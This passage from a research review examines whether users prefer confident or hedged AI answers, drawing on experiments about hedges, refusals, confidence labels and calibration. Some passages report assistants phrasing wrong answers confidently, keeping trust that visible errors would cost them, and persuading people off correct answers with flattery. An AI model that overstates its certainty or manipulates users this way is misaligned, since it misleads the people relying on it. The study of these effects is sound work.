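The voters also differ from typical users. They compare two replies side by side and don't have to act on either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared three preference datasets, looking at conversations in which users made claims. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who scored low on openness, and more of its users' claims were invalid than in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. People with firm, mistaken views may react to a reply that expresses doubt differently than people who want to know something.

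*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines raters who give very different scores to texts with the same meaning, and suggests that they form their preferences on the spot from surface wording. Some votes for confident replies could also be reactions to wording rather than settled preferences, and a different layout or question might change them.

### A cleaner comparison

A clean test to distinguish the two explanations would show people each answer in hedged, plain and overtly confident versions, with the same facts, format and level of detail. Neutral filler could equalize the length. Half the answers would be right and half wrong, and the instructions would ask which reply people preferred without mentioning uncertainty.

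| Comparison | If people only dislike hedges | If people like certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and hedged | Plain wins | Plain wins |
| Boosted and plain | No clear winner | Boosted wins |
| Boosted and hedged | Boosted wins | Boosted wins by the widest margin |

Participants should also choose again after learning which answers were right. If they then switched to the version that had hedged its wrong answers, their first choice would be a poor measure of what they wanted from an assistant.

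*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used similar controls to study refusals. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct and a false answer to each of 84 general questions, in a similar format. Each of the 599 participants judged 18 replies from a system that refused often, occasionally or never. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers. False answers satisfied them more than refusals did, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

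Explaining refusals made people more satisfied with them only when refusals were infrequent. Refusing also didn't make the system seem more credible, since participants rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike getting no answer, but it didn't test whether they dislike hedged answers. It also measured satisfaction with single replies instead of choices between replies.

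In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), every participant thought it would be useful to know how sure an assistant is, and one said it would help in deciding how much more research to do. But participants understood confidence differently, and one took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust and satisfaction than overly confident wording. Both findings are evidence against a general dislike of uncertainty, but neither comes from people choosing between replies that differed only in how confident they sounded.

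### The commercial case for decisive answers

Some people argue that assistants should be decisive because users want them to be. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* raises this objection to its own proposals: constant hedging slows people down and can look like incompetence, especially in fast work such as coding. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a similar warning from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, that users could quickly become frustrated and leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance even 30% of the time.

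Xing's example is about abstention, which is where the evidence that users dislike uncertainty is strongest. Refusals won only about 13% of their comparisons on Chatbot Arena, and participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. Replies that expressed more uncertainty still won 41% of the time on Chatbot Arena and about half the time in the other two datasets. Users therefore probably dislike a hedged answer much less than no answer.

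The metacognition paper recommends roughly this approach, in which an assistant gives its answer in full and flags only the doubtful part, such as one date or one line of code. The proposal doesn't cover creative tasks, where users may welcome invention. For factual questions, it preserves useful answers that would be lost if the assistant abstained. In a simulation based on a typical model, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

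To flag only the doubtful parts of a reply, an assistant must know which parts are doubtful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges on an AI partner's messages. When the researchers placed hedges only on wrong messages, people's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 fell on correct messages, and hedging had no significant effect on acceptance of either wrong or correct messages. Accurate hedges can warn people about errors with little effect on whether they accept the rest of a reply, but current models may not place them accurately enough.

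Votes are also a questionable justification for assertive replies. If people prefer these replies partly because they miss the errors, their votes don't show that they would accept those errors in return for a firmer tone. Results from Nahar and colleagues complicate this point, because people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. But the researchers chose the questions, and participants might have felt differently about a mistake in their own tax return.

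### Evidence from products

The commercial argument is about whether users stay, which votes and satisfaction ratings don't measure. Xing's warning is a prediction, and the metacognition paper answers the objection with a design proposal. Neither includes retention figures.

Chat logs offer a little evidence about refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined the feedback people gave during real conversations in two collections, LMSYS and WildChat. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were not meaningfully more common before negative feedback than before positive feedback. This suggests that refusals weren't a major source of complaints, but the feedback doesn't include users who left without complaining. It is also weak evidence of how users would react to an assistant that abstains on 30% of questions.

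Companies have not consistently made their newer models sound more confident. Findeis and colleagues compared newer models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. A positive score means that a model's statements were more confident than GPT-4o's. Claude models' scores rose from 0.00 for Sonnet 3.7 to 0.20 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's fell from 0.13 for GPT-5 Chat to −0.12 for GPT-5.1 Chat, then rose to 0.01 for GPT-5.3 Chat. Google's stayed between 0.41 and 0.57. If confident wording reliably kept users, one might expect all three companies to move towards it, though they changed many other things between releases.

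An AI company could test the argument by randomly giving some users an assistant that flags its doubtful claims, then comparing how many people in each group still use their assistant months later. The company would also need to track how often people acted on wrong answers. Otherwise, the more confident assistant could keep more users only because they never noticed its mistakes.

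## What confident wording does to trust, belief and checking

Votes and satisfaction ratings record which replies people liked, but not what they went on to believe or whether they looked anything up. To measure these effects, researchers vary how sure an assistant sounds and record what people do with its answers.

### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers, with links to sources, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

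One group saw only plain statements. For the other two groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). The rest of each answer stayed the same. The figures below are estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | General hedges |
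|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Desire to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. General hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but neither change was statistically significant. The fall in agreement is much smaller than in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, where players saw only the opening words of a reply. Kim's participants saw the whole answer and its sources, so the hedge was one cue among several.

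The hedges gave no clue to which answers were wrong, because the researchers placed them at random. Accuracy rose because people became more cautious about an AI that was wrong half the time. When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group got 52.0% of questions right if the answer had a hedge and 43.6% if it didn't, a gain of 8.4 points. When the AI was right, a hedge cost them 3.0 points (89.2% against 92.2%). If an assistant is right with probability *a*, a randomly placed hedge therefore changes its users' accuracy by

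$$8.4(1-a) - 3.0a$$

percentage points. This is positive only when *a* is below about 0.74. For general hedges, the gain was 15.2 points and the cost 11.7, so the threshold is about 0.57. These thresholds are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis and people might react differently to an assistant they knew to be reliable. But they suggest that scattering first-person hedges over the answers of an assistant that is right nine times in ten would make its users about 2 points less accurate. Hedges on the wrong answers alone would not have this cost.

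First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers without one. When the AI stated a wrong answer plainly, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge and 32.8% for the general group. This may be because people attributed the two kinds of hedge to different sources of doubt. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group pointed to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the general group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

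Access to the AI affected how often people checked answers far more than hedging did. Participants without the AI said they had searched the web for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for those who saw the AI's plain answers. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched for 34% of questions with hedged answers and 23% of the others. Participants also overstated how much they checked. Across the three groups with the AI, they said they had used its linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers but clicked a link for 31% to 35%.

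People can use a warning about uncertainty as a substitute for checking the answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty displays for word fragments, the relations stated in an answer, and the whole answer. The relation-level display reduced link clicks and web searches, and people reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. Marking word fragments made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors.

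### Plain statements and changes of belief

People can change how strongly they believe something without changing their answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* measured this with 304 people, who judged factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI response. The slider had no midpoint, so everyone had to lean one way. The responses were hedged, plain (which the researchers called "medium confidence") or boosted, with little or much supporting detail.

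They subtracted 50 from each rating, so that its sign showed which side the person was on. For an initial belief $x_i$ and a later belief $x_p$,

$$\text{belief shift} = a\,(x_p - x_i),$$

where *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Suppose someone gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, reads a response supporting it and moves to 60%. The shift is 10 − (−20) = 30, and the person has also switched sides. A move from 30% to 45% would be a shift of 15 without a switch.

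| Wording | Average shift towards the AI | Moved away from the AI | Self-rated influence of the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% | 56.7 |
| Plain | 15.6 | 17.6% | 63.1 |
| Boosted | 13.2 | 17.5% | 61.9 |

Plain and boosted responses both shifted beliefs significantly more than hedged ones, but only plain responses made people significantly more likely to switch sides. The researchers didn't compare the two directly, so plain responses may not be more persuasive than boosted ones. Still, they found no sign that boosters add anything, which fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that raters didn't favour them. By default, the model wrote in the plain style and hedged only when the researchers asked it to.

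Every response about a factual claim in this study was correct, so people who discounted a hedged one were discounting accurate information. In about 10% of trials, participants misread which side the AI's response supported. They moved away from the AI's position in 75% of those trials, compared with 13% of the others. But wording didn't significantly affect how often they misread a response, so misreading doesn't explain why hedged responses shifted beliefs less.

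### Following the label, right or wrong

Hedging helped Kim's participants when the answer was wrong but hindered participants in the belief study when the answer was right. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations in one experiment. Each of 184 people tried 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI and could change their answer. A label described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

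The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Its confidence label was calibrated on eight puzzles, meaning it showed high confidence for a right suggestion or low confidence for a wrong one. The label was reversed on seven puzzles and showed moderate confidence on the other five. Calibrated labels raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points over their first attempts, while miscalibrated labels raised it by 2 points.

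The researchers also measured how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and how often they kept a wrong answer when the AI offered the right one. They scored each mistake with an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means people made the mistake more often than they avoided it.

| AI's suggestion | Label | Mistake | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | High confidence (miscalibrated) | Gave up a right answer | 0.46 |
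| Wrong | Low confidence (calibrated) | Gave up a right answer | 0.14 |
| Right | High confidence (calibrated) | Kept a wrong answer | 0.54 |
| Right | Low confidence (miscalibrated) | Kept a wrong answer | 6.29 |

Labels that showed too little confidence had the largest effect. People usually rejected a correct suggestion if it was labeled low-confidence, even though their own answer was wrong.

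Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label didn't match the quality of the advice. But simply following the labels could also explain the results, since people who did so would do well when the labels were calibrated and badly when they weren't. The design can't separate these explanations, because miscalibrated labels always showed high confidence for wrong suggestions and low confidence for right ones.

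Participants also rated each suggestion's usefulness on a four-point scale. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87, while calibrated suggestions averaged 2.21 and miscalibrated ones 2.09. The AI's apparent confidence therefore mattered about five times as much to these ratings as whether that confidence was justified. Even the smaller gap may not be due to calibration, since it could also arise if more of the calibrated suggestions were labeled high-confidence.

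### Labels, percentages and sources

Every participant interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* wanted to know how sure an assistant was. For the same project, the researchers also surveyed 1,000 US users of AI and ran an experiment with 5,151 more. In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, and 59% said so for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking a chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

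In the experiment, each person saw a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with one of six displays:

- no indicator
- a small label reading high or low confidence
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- the same high or low rating in a more prominent chat bubble
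- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree..."

People rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked them to rate their trust and overall impression again. Before people learned whether the answer was right, high-confidence answers scored 3.77 for perceived accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Correct answers scored 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Expressing high confidence therefore raised perceived accuracy as much as being correct did, though both effects were small. The wrong answers included watering a snake plant every day and starting a drug at five times the usual dose.

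The type of display made little difference either. The effect sizes below are the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Rating | Higher | Lower | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, before the reveal | Confidence label | Percentage | 0.13 |
| Trust, before the reveal | Source icons | Percentage | 0.16 |
| Enough information to judge the answer | Sources with a sentence | Chat bubble | 0.14 |
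| Impression, before the reveal | Source icons | Chat bubble | 0.20 |
| Trust, after the reveal | Right answer | Wrong answer | 1.94 |
| Impression, after the reveal | Right answer | Wrong answer | 2.40 |

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust or impression. The topic still did, and people trusted the medical answers less than the others.

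High confidence also led to a larger fall in trust after the reveal, averaging 0.57 points compared with 0.41 for low confidence. The researchers suggest that people judge a confident mistake more harshly. But part of the larger fall could just be the loss of any extra trust that high confidence had created before the reveal. Comparing final trust after confident and doubtful mistakes would show whether confident ones did lasting damage.

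The weak effects may also reflect the setting. Participants saw one exchange, presented as someone else's, and didn't have to act on it. Nobody saw two displays side by side, so the results can't show which one people would choose.

People also disagreed about what a confidence rating meant. Some of the eight interviewees read a percentage as the chance that the whole answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. For a reply with several claims, "85%" could mean that there is a 15% chance the reply is wrong, that roughly one claim in seven is wrong, or that most of the reply follows a source that may itself be mistaken. A rating could be well calibrated under one meaning and still mislead users who assume another.

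### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

Participants in that experiment learned the right answer within minutes, which seldom happens outside a laboratory. Jones and colleagues tested how much this feedback matters by comparing people who learned the right answer after each conversation with people who didn't. The assistant was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four, and in the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer.

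| Participant's view before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People relied much less on the assistant that had misled them when they received feedback. Without feedback, four wrong answers made no significant difference to how much they relied on it, although earlier studies of human advisers had found that people can sometimes judge advice without feedback.

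People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the experiment with confident participants, assistants persuaded 81% of those they disagreed with when arguing for a right answer and 48% when arguing for a wrong one. Many people resisted a false claim but didn't become more suspicious of the assistant that made it. In the experiment with unsure participants, those without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally.

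In a fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in their first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 realized it was an AI, so some of their trust may have come from what they already expected of AI. A record of helpful advice added little to that trust, but learning of GPT-5's mistakes reduced it.

None of these experiments varied how confident the assistant sounded. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as it could, so its wording, arguments and flattery all contributed. For comparison, some participants received only a message stating that a particular answer was correct, with no argument. When the message contradicted a correct answer they were confident in, 17% changed their minds, compared with 42% after a conversation with the assistant. Most of the assistant's influence on these people therefore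 came from something other than flatly stating an answer.

In ordinary use, people get little of the feedback that made people more careful. They mostly ask about things they don't know, so they are unlikely to notice an error. Someone who follows career or diet advice may wait months for a result, and a disappointing one could have many causes. Questions about history or relationships may never get a definite answer. Players in the trivia game of Zhou and colleagues saw the result of every round and learned whether the assistant's confident answers were more reliable than its hedged ones, but users in these situations can't. An overconfident assistant also keeps trust that it would lose if its mistakes were visible.

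### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Bad advice can also stop people from recognizing what they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong.

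In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The next experiment, with 812 people, added a financial incentive. Half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Everyone also rated their confidence in each response.

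| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

The AI's advice made its users overconfident as well as wrong. If the ratings are read as percentages, their confidence was 66 points above their accuracy when nothing was at stake and 57 points above it when money was. People without the AI were fairly well calibrated, with confidence 2 to 5 points above their accuracy.

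This may also explain why the payments didn't bring back "I don't know" answers. Someone who gains as much for a right answer as they lose for a wrong one should answer whenever their chance of being right is above 50%, as under the AA-Omniscience scoring rule. Average confidence was 73.5, so answering looked like a good bet. People's mistake was being too confident, and the payments barely changed their confidence.

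Money made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately. In a later experiment with a reminder before every question, the share of questions that people with the AI declined rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% for people without it. People also rarely declined when the AI's answer appeared without their asking, as summaries do in some search engines. With nothing at stake, they declined 1% of questions, compared with 35% without AI.

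The experiments varied access to the advice, the money at stake and whether the advice appeared automatically, but they didn't compare confident wording with hedged wording. They show that wrong answers can harm people's judgment, but not how much of the harm came from the confident wording. Adding a group that saw the same wrong answers with a hedge would help measure this. If those people declined far more often, confident wording would be an important cause, and if they didn't, having an answer to copy would be enough to cause the harm.

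The loss in accuracy also depends on the choice of questions. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered these questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one.

### Reliance and preference

A person can rely less on a hedged answer and still be glad of the hedge. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the assistant replies that they probably are but that it isn't sure. The person calls a pharmacist instead of acting on the reply. A researcher measuring reliance would record that the hedge reduced it, but the person might choose the same assistant again because of the warning. Someone who acted on an unhedged answer might also have wanted a warning.

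Reliance data can show that people treat confidence as information. Participants followed high-confidence suggestions more readily than low-confidence ones and searched more often after a first-person hedge. This is sensible if an assistant is usually more accurate when it sounds more confident, and people could do it without liking confident speech. The same reasoning applies to the usefulness ratings in the logic-puzzle experiment, because advice from a source that seems sure is more useful to someone who has no other way of judging it.

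The desire-to-use ratings collected by Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring preference. First-person hedges lowered them from 3.25 to 2.91, although the people who saw those hedges gave more accurate answers. Participants seemed to prefer the less helpful assistant, but they rated the AI before learning which answers were wrong, so they couldn't have known that the hedges had helped. General hedges didn't lower the ratings, which is evidence that participants didn't dislike every expression of doubt.

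Conversation logs don't provide the missing evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that the logs record what users write next but miss most of what users privately believe and later decide.

None of these experiments had people use both a confident assistant and a more cautious one, learn how often each had been right, and then choose which to keep. So people may have relied less on hedged answers because they dislike hedges, or because they understood that a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong.

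## The case that the preference comes from stable psychology

Psychologists were studying how people choose between confident and cautious human advisers long before chat assistants existed. If people already favoured the confident ones, their preference for confident assistants could be the same habit. To count as stable, the preference would have to persist even after people got used to something else.

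Suppose a woman with a swollen ankle prefers a doctor who says "It's a sprain" to one who says "It's probably a sprain." She may simply like certainty and dislike open questions. She may want the doctor who knows more and take the firmer answer as a sign of knowledge. Or she may have a lasting trait that makes her want firm answers about everything, while her neighbour is happy with "probably". These explanations predict different behaviour. If she wanted knowledge, she should change doctors when she learns that the firmer one is often wrong, but if she likes certainty in itself, she has a reason to stay. If the cause is a trait, she and her neighbour should still differ years later.

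### Two advisers with the same record

Formal measures such as the Brier score rate forecasts by how accurate their probabilities are. Yates, Price and colleagues (1996), in *Good probabilistic forecasters*, found that people who receive forecasts judge them differently. These recipients put weight on whether a forecast pointed to the right outcome, paid special attention to how extreme it was, and wanted a good explanation.

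Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested whether people prefer forecasters who make extreme judgments. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was fairly well calibrated and the extreme adviser was overconfident. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility* that both advisers agreed on whether each of 24 stocks was more likely to rise or fall, and were right about 18 of them, but the extreme adviser was 15 percentage points more confident. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme adviser gave it 80%.

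Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). They also thought this adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence affected how many correct calls the students thought each had made, although both had made the same number.

To model these results quantitatively, Price and Stone assumed that people take a more confident adviser to be more knowledgeable and more often right. They called this assumption the confidence heuristic. Consistent with the model, students' beliefs about the advisers' knowledge and correctness were related to which adviser they preferred.

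That relationship doesn't prove that the beliefs came first. A student who liked the extreme adviser for some other reason might also have credited that adviser with more knowledge. *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* (Wesson, 2005) cites a similar caution that people may find a speaker credible because the speaker has already persuaded them.

Another possible explanation is how individual stocks were scored. In a simplified version of the experiment, the moderate adviser gives every favoured outcome a 75% chance and the extreme adviser gives it 90%.

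| Outcome | Stocks | Moderate adviser's squared error | Extreme adviser's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 18 | 0.0625 | 0.0100 |
| Not as predicted | 6 | 0.5625 | 0.8100 |
| Average (Brier score) | 24 | 0.1875 | 0.2100 |

The extreme adviser has the worse Brier score but is closer to the truth on 18 of the 24 stocks, so a student who compared the advisers one stock at a time would usually find the overconfident one more accurate. Price and Stone acknowledged a related possibility, that students preferred the extreme adviser because extreme judgments were easier to tell apart. In either case, students could prefer the extreme adviser without holding any general belief that confident people know more.

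### When confidence is good evidence

Calling the rule a heuristic can make it sound like a mistake, but it is often sound reasoning. Suppose experts speak confidently 70% of the time and novices 30% of the time, and a stranger is equally likely to be either. If the stranger speaks confidently, Bayes' rule gives the probability of expertise as

$$\Pr(\text{expert} \mid \text{confident}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.7.$$

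One confident statement raises the probability that a stranger has expertise from 50% to 70%, and one hesitant statement lowers it to 30%. A person who prefers the confident stranger may care only about expertise.

The strength of the evidence depends on how differently experts and novices talk. If novices learn to sound confident 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a 54% probability that a confident speaker is an expert. If they match the experts' 70%, confidence carries no information and the probability stays at 50%.

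Wesson describes a model by Thomas and McFadyen (1995) that explains why people might argue with confidence that matches the quality of their information. When two people want to reach the best joint decision, both gain from this because the better-informed person wins the argument and neither has to verify the other's facts. The model treats this as a social norm, which some speakers can exploit by sounding surer than they should. They may gain influence at first but lose their reputation once others notice.

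Whether confidence indicates accuracy depends on the conditions. Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed research on eyewitness identifications of suspects. According to a Neuroscience News summary, *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, they found that a witness's confidence is informative only at the first identification. By the time of a trial, repeated identifications may have made the witness more confident without adding any knowledge.

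Training can have a similar effect on an assistant's wording, and a rule that works with people can then mislead the assistant's users. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time. It states 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong answers plainly, and hedges the rest. Before a user reads an answer, the odds that it is right are 3 to 1. A plain statement multiplies those odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, which raises the probability from 75% to 76%. A user who reasons correctly but assumes the 70% and 30% rates from the human example would multiply the odds by 7 ÷ 3 and arrive at 88%, because those rates describe people and not this assistant.

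### What happens when a confident adviser is wrong

If people like certainty for its own sake, some of their preference for a confident adviser should remain after they learn that the adviser is unreliable, whereas the preference should disappear if they only took confidence as a sign of knowledge. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this with fictional court cases.

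Jarrett (2007), *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the first experiment, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain, and in half the versions made an error about when a thief had left the victim's room. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. An uncertain witness who made the error was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who didn't.

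In a second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, the participants believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

These results led to the calibration hypothesis, which holds that people trust an adviser whose confidence matches the adviser's accuracy. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, add that people presume an adviser is well calibrated until they have evidence about the adviser's calibration. People therefore trust confident advisers more at first, as the confidence heuristic predicts, but these advisers lose this advantage once people can compare their confidence with the facts.

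Sah and colleagues tested the two hypotheses against each other. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants assigned probabilities to 14 weight bands, then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning $100. Advisers averaged either 95% or 30% confidence. On the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. At the end, they rated the adviser's credibility on six statements, including "I trusted my advisor" and "I liked my advisor".

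The researchers repeated the design in a second study with 377 people and five photographs. This time, some participants received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some received none, and some could buy it with one of the lottery tickets they were earning. The table shows average credibility ratings out of 5.

| Feedback | Adviser's record | 95% confident | 30% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
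| Free (first study) | Right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Free (first study) | Wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Free (second study) | Right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Free (second study) | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| None (second study) | Right or wrong | 3.54 | 3.20 |

When feedback was free, people in both studies gave the lowest ratings to the confident adviser who was always wrong. Without feedback, they couldn't tell whether the confident adviser was right or wrong, so they preferred that adviser either way.

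Accuracy still mattered more to people than calibration. By the definition of overconfidence used for assistants, an adviser who is always right at 30% confidence is underconfident by 70 points, while one who is always wrong at 30% is overconfident by only 30, yet people rated the accurate one much higher. In the second study, expressing low confidence barely lowered the ratings of an accurate adviser.

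The researchers also measured how far each adviser moved people's estimates:

$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{adviser's estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}.$$

A score of 0 means that a participant ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means that the participant adopted it completely. These are the averages from the second study.

| Feedback | 95% confident | 30% confident |
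|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

People followed a confident adviser they couldn't check about as closely as one they knew to be accurate, even though they rated the unverified adviser as clearly less credible (3.54 against 4.41).

When participants could buy feedback, confidence also discouraged them from checking. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Among people who bought none, confidence raised the adviser's influence from 0.42 to 0.83. Confidence made no difference among those who bought some, but people who pay for feedback may also be less easily swayed by confidence.

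These experiments are evidence against the idea that people like confident advice for its own sake. If they did, the confident adviser who was always wrong should have kept some advantage over the unconfident one, but the confident adviser did worse. The experiments also suggest why Price and Stone's students still preferred the overconfident adviser despite seeing the results. Sah and colleagues point out that those students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid little attention to accuracy. A 15-point difference in confidence may also have been too small to make the overconfidence noticeable.

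The laboratory conditions in which the rule failed are unusual, though. The adviser was wrong five times in a row, and participants found out immediately. Users of chat assistants seldom get such feedback, and without it, the unsure participants studied by Jones and colleagues kept following an assistant that had always been wrong.

### Confident advisers and certain advice

People might dislike an adviser who sounds unsure without disliking advice that admits uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished between these two reactions in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event and forecast the outcome, then rated the quality of the advice or chose between two advisers.

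Much of the advice concerned sports games and came from betting markets, so it was good however the researchers worded it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wording.

| Wording | Adviser | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| "The Chicago Cubs will win this game" | Confident | Certain |
| "I am not sure, but I think..." followed by the same prediction | Unsure | Certain |
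| A 57% chance that the Cubs will win | Confident | Uncertain |
| The Cubs are "more likely to win this game" | Confident | Uncertain |

People gave lower ratings to advisers who said they weren't sure. But they rated uncertain advice as highly as certain advice, or higher, whether it came as a percentage, a range of scores or a statement that one team was more likely to win. When choosing between advisers, most picked the one whose advice included uncertainty. The one exception was that people disliked an otherwise confident adviser adding "probably".

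People's inferences about how much an adviser knows explain this pattern well. An adviser who says "I'm not sure" admits to not knowing. One who says "57%" reports that the game is close, and must know something about the teams to say 57% instead of 50% or 70%. "Probably" may be read either way, which could be why it did worse. If people disliked uncertainty itself, the percentage should have lost too.

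Kim and colleagues found a similar difference with an AI adviser. People were less keen to use it when it hedged in the first person, but general hedges did not have this effect.

Gaertig and Simmons went on to test whether people follow uncertain advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied* (2023), they ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants and paid them for accurate predictions. Most studies were about basketball, baseball or American football, one was about deaths from COVID-19, and one about other people's survey answers. Participants made a prediction, saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, and in most studies chose which of the two predictions to submit.

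In half the conditions, people saw only the adviser's guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. In the other half, the guess came with an interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one of the studies, people were more likely to follow the guess when it had an interval, though some of these differences were not statistically significant. The result did not depend on the width of the interval, the quality of the advice or whether people knew the adviser's record.

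Gaertig and Simmons offer two possible reasons. An adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen may seem less credible to people who know that the world is uncertain. An interval also lets people check their own predictions. Someone who predicted 70 points may abandon that prediction after seeing that it lies outside the adviser's range. Under this second explanation, the interval helps because it provides useful information, whether or not people like the adviser's manner.

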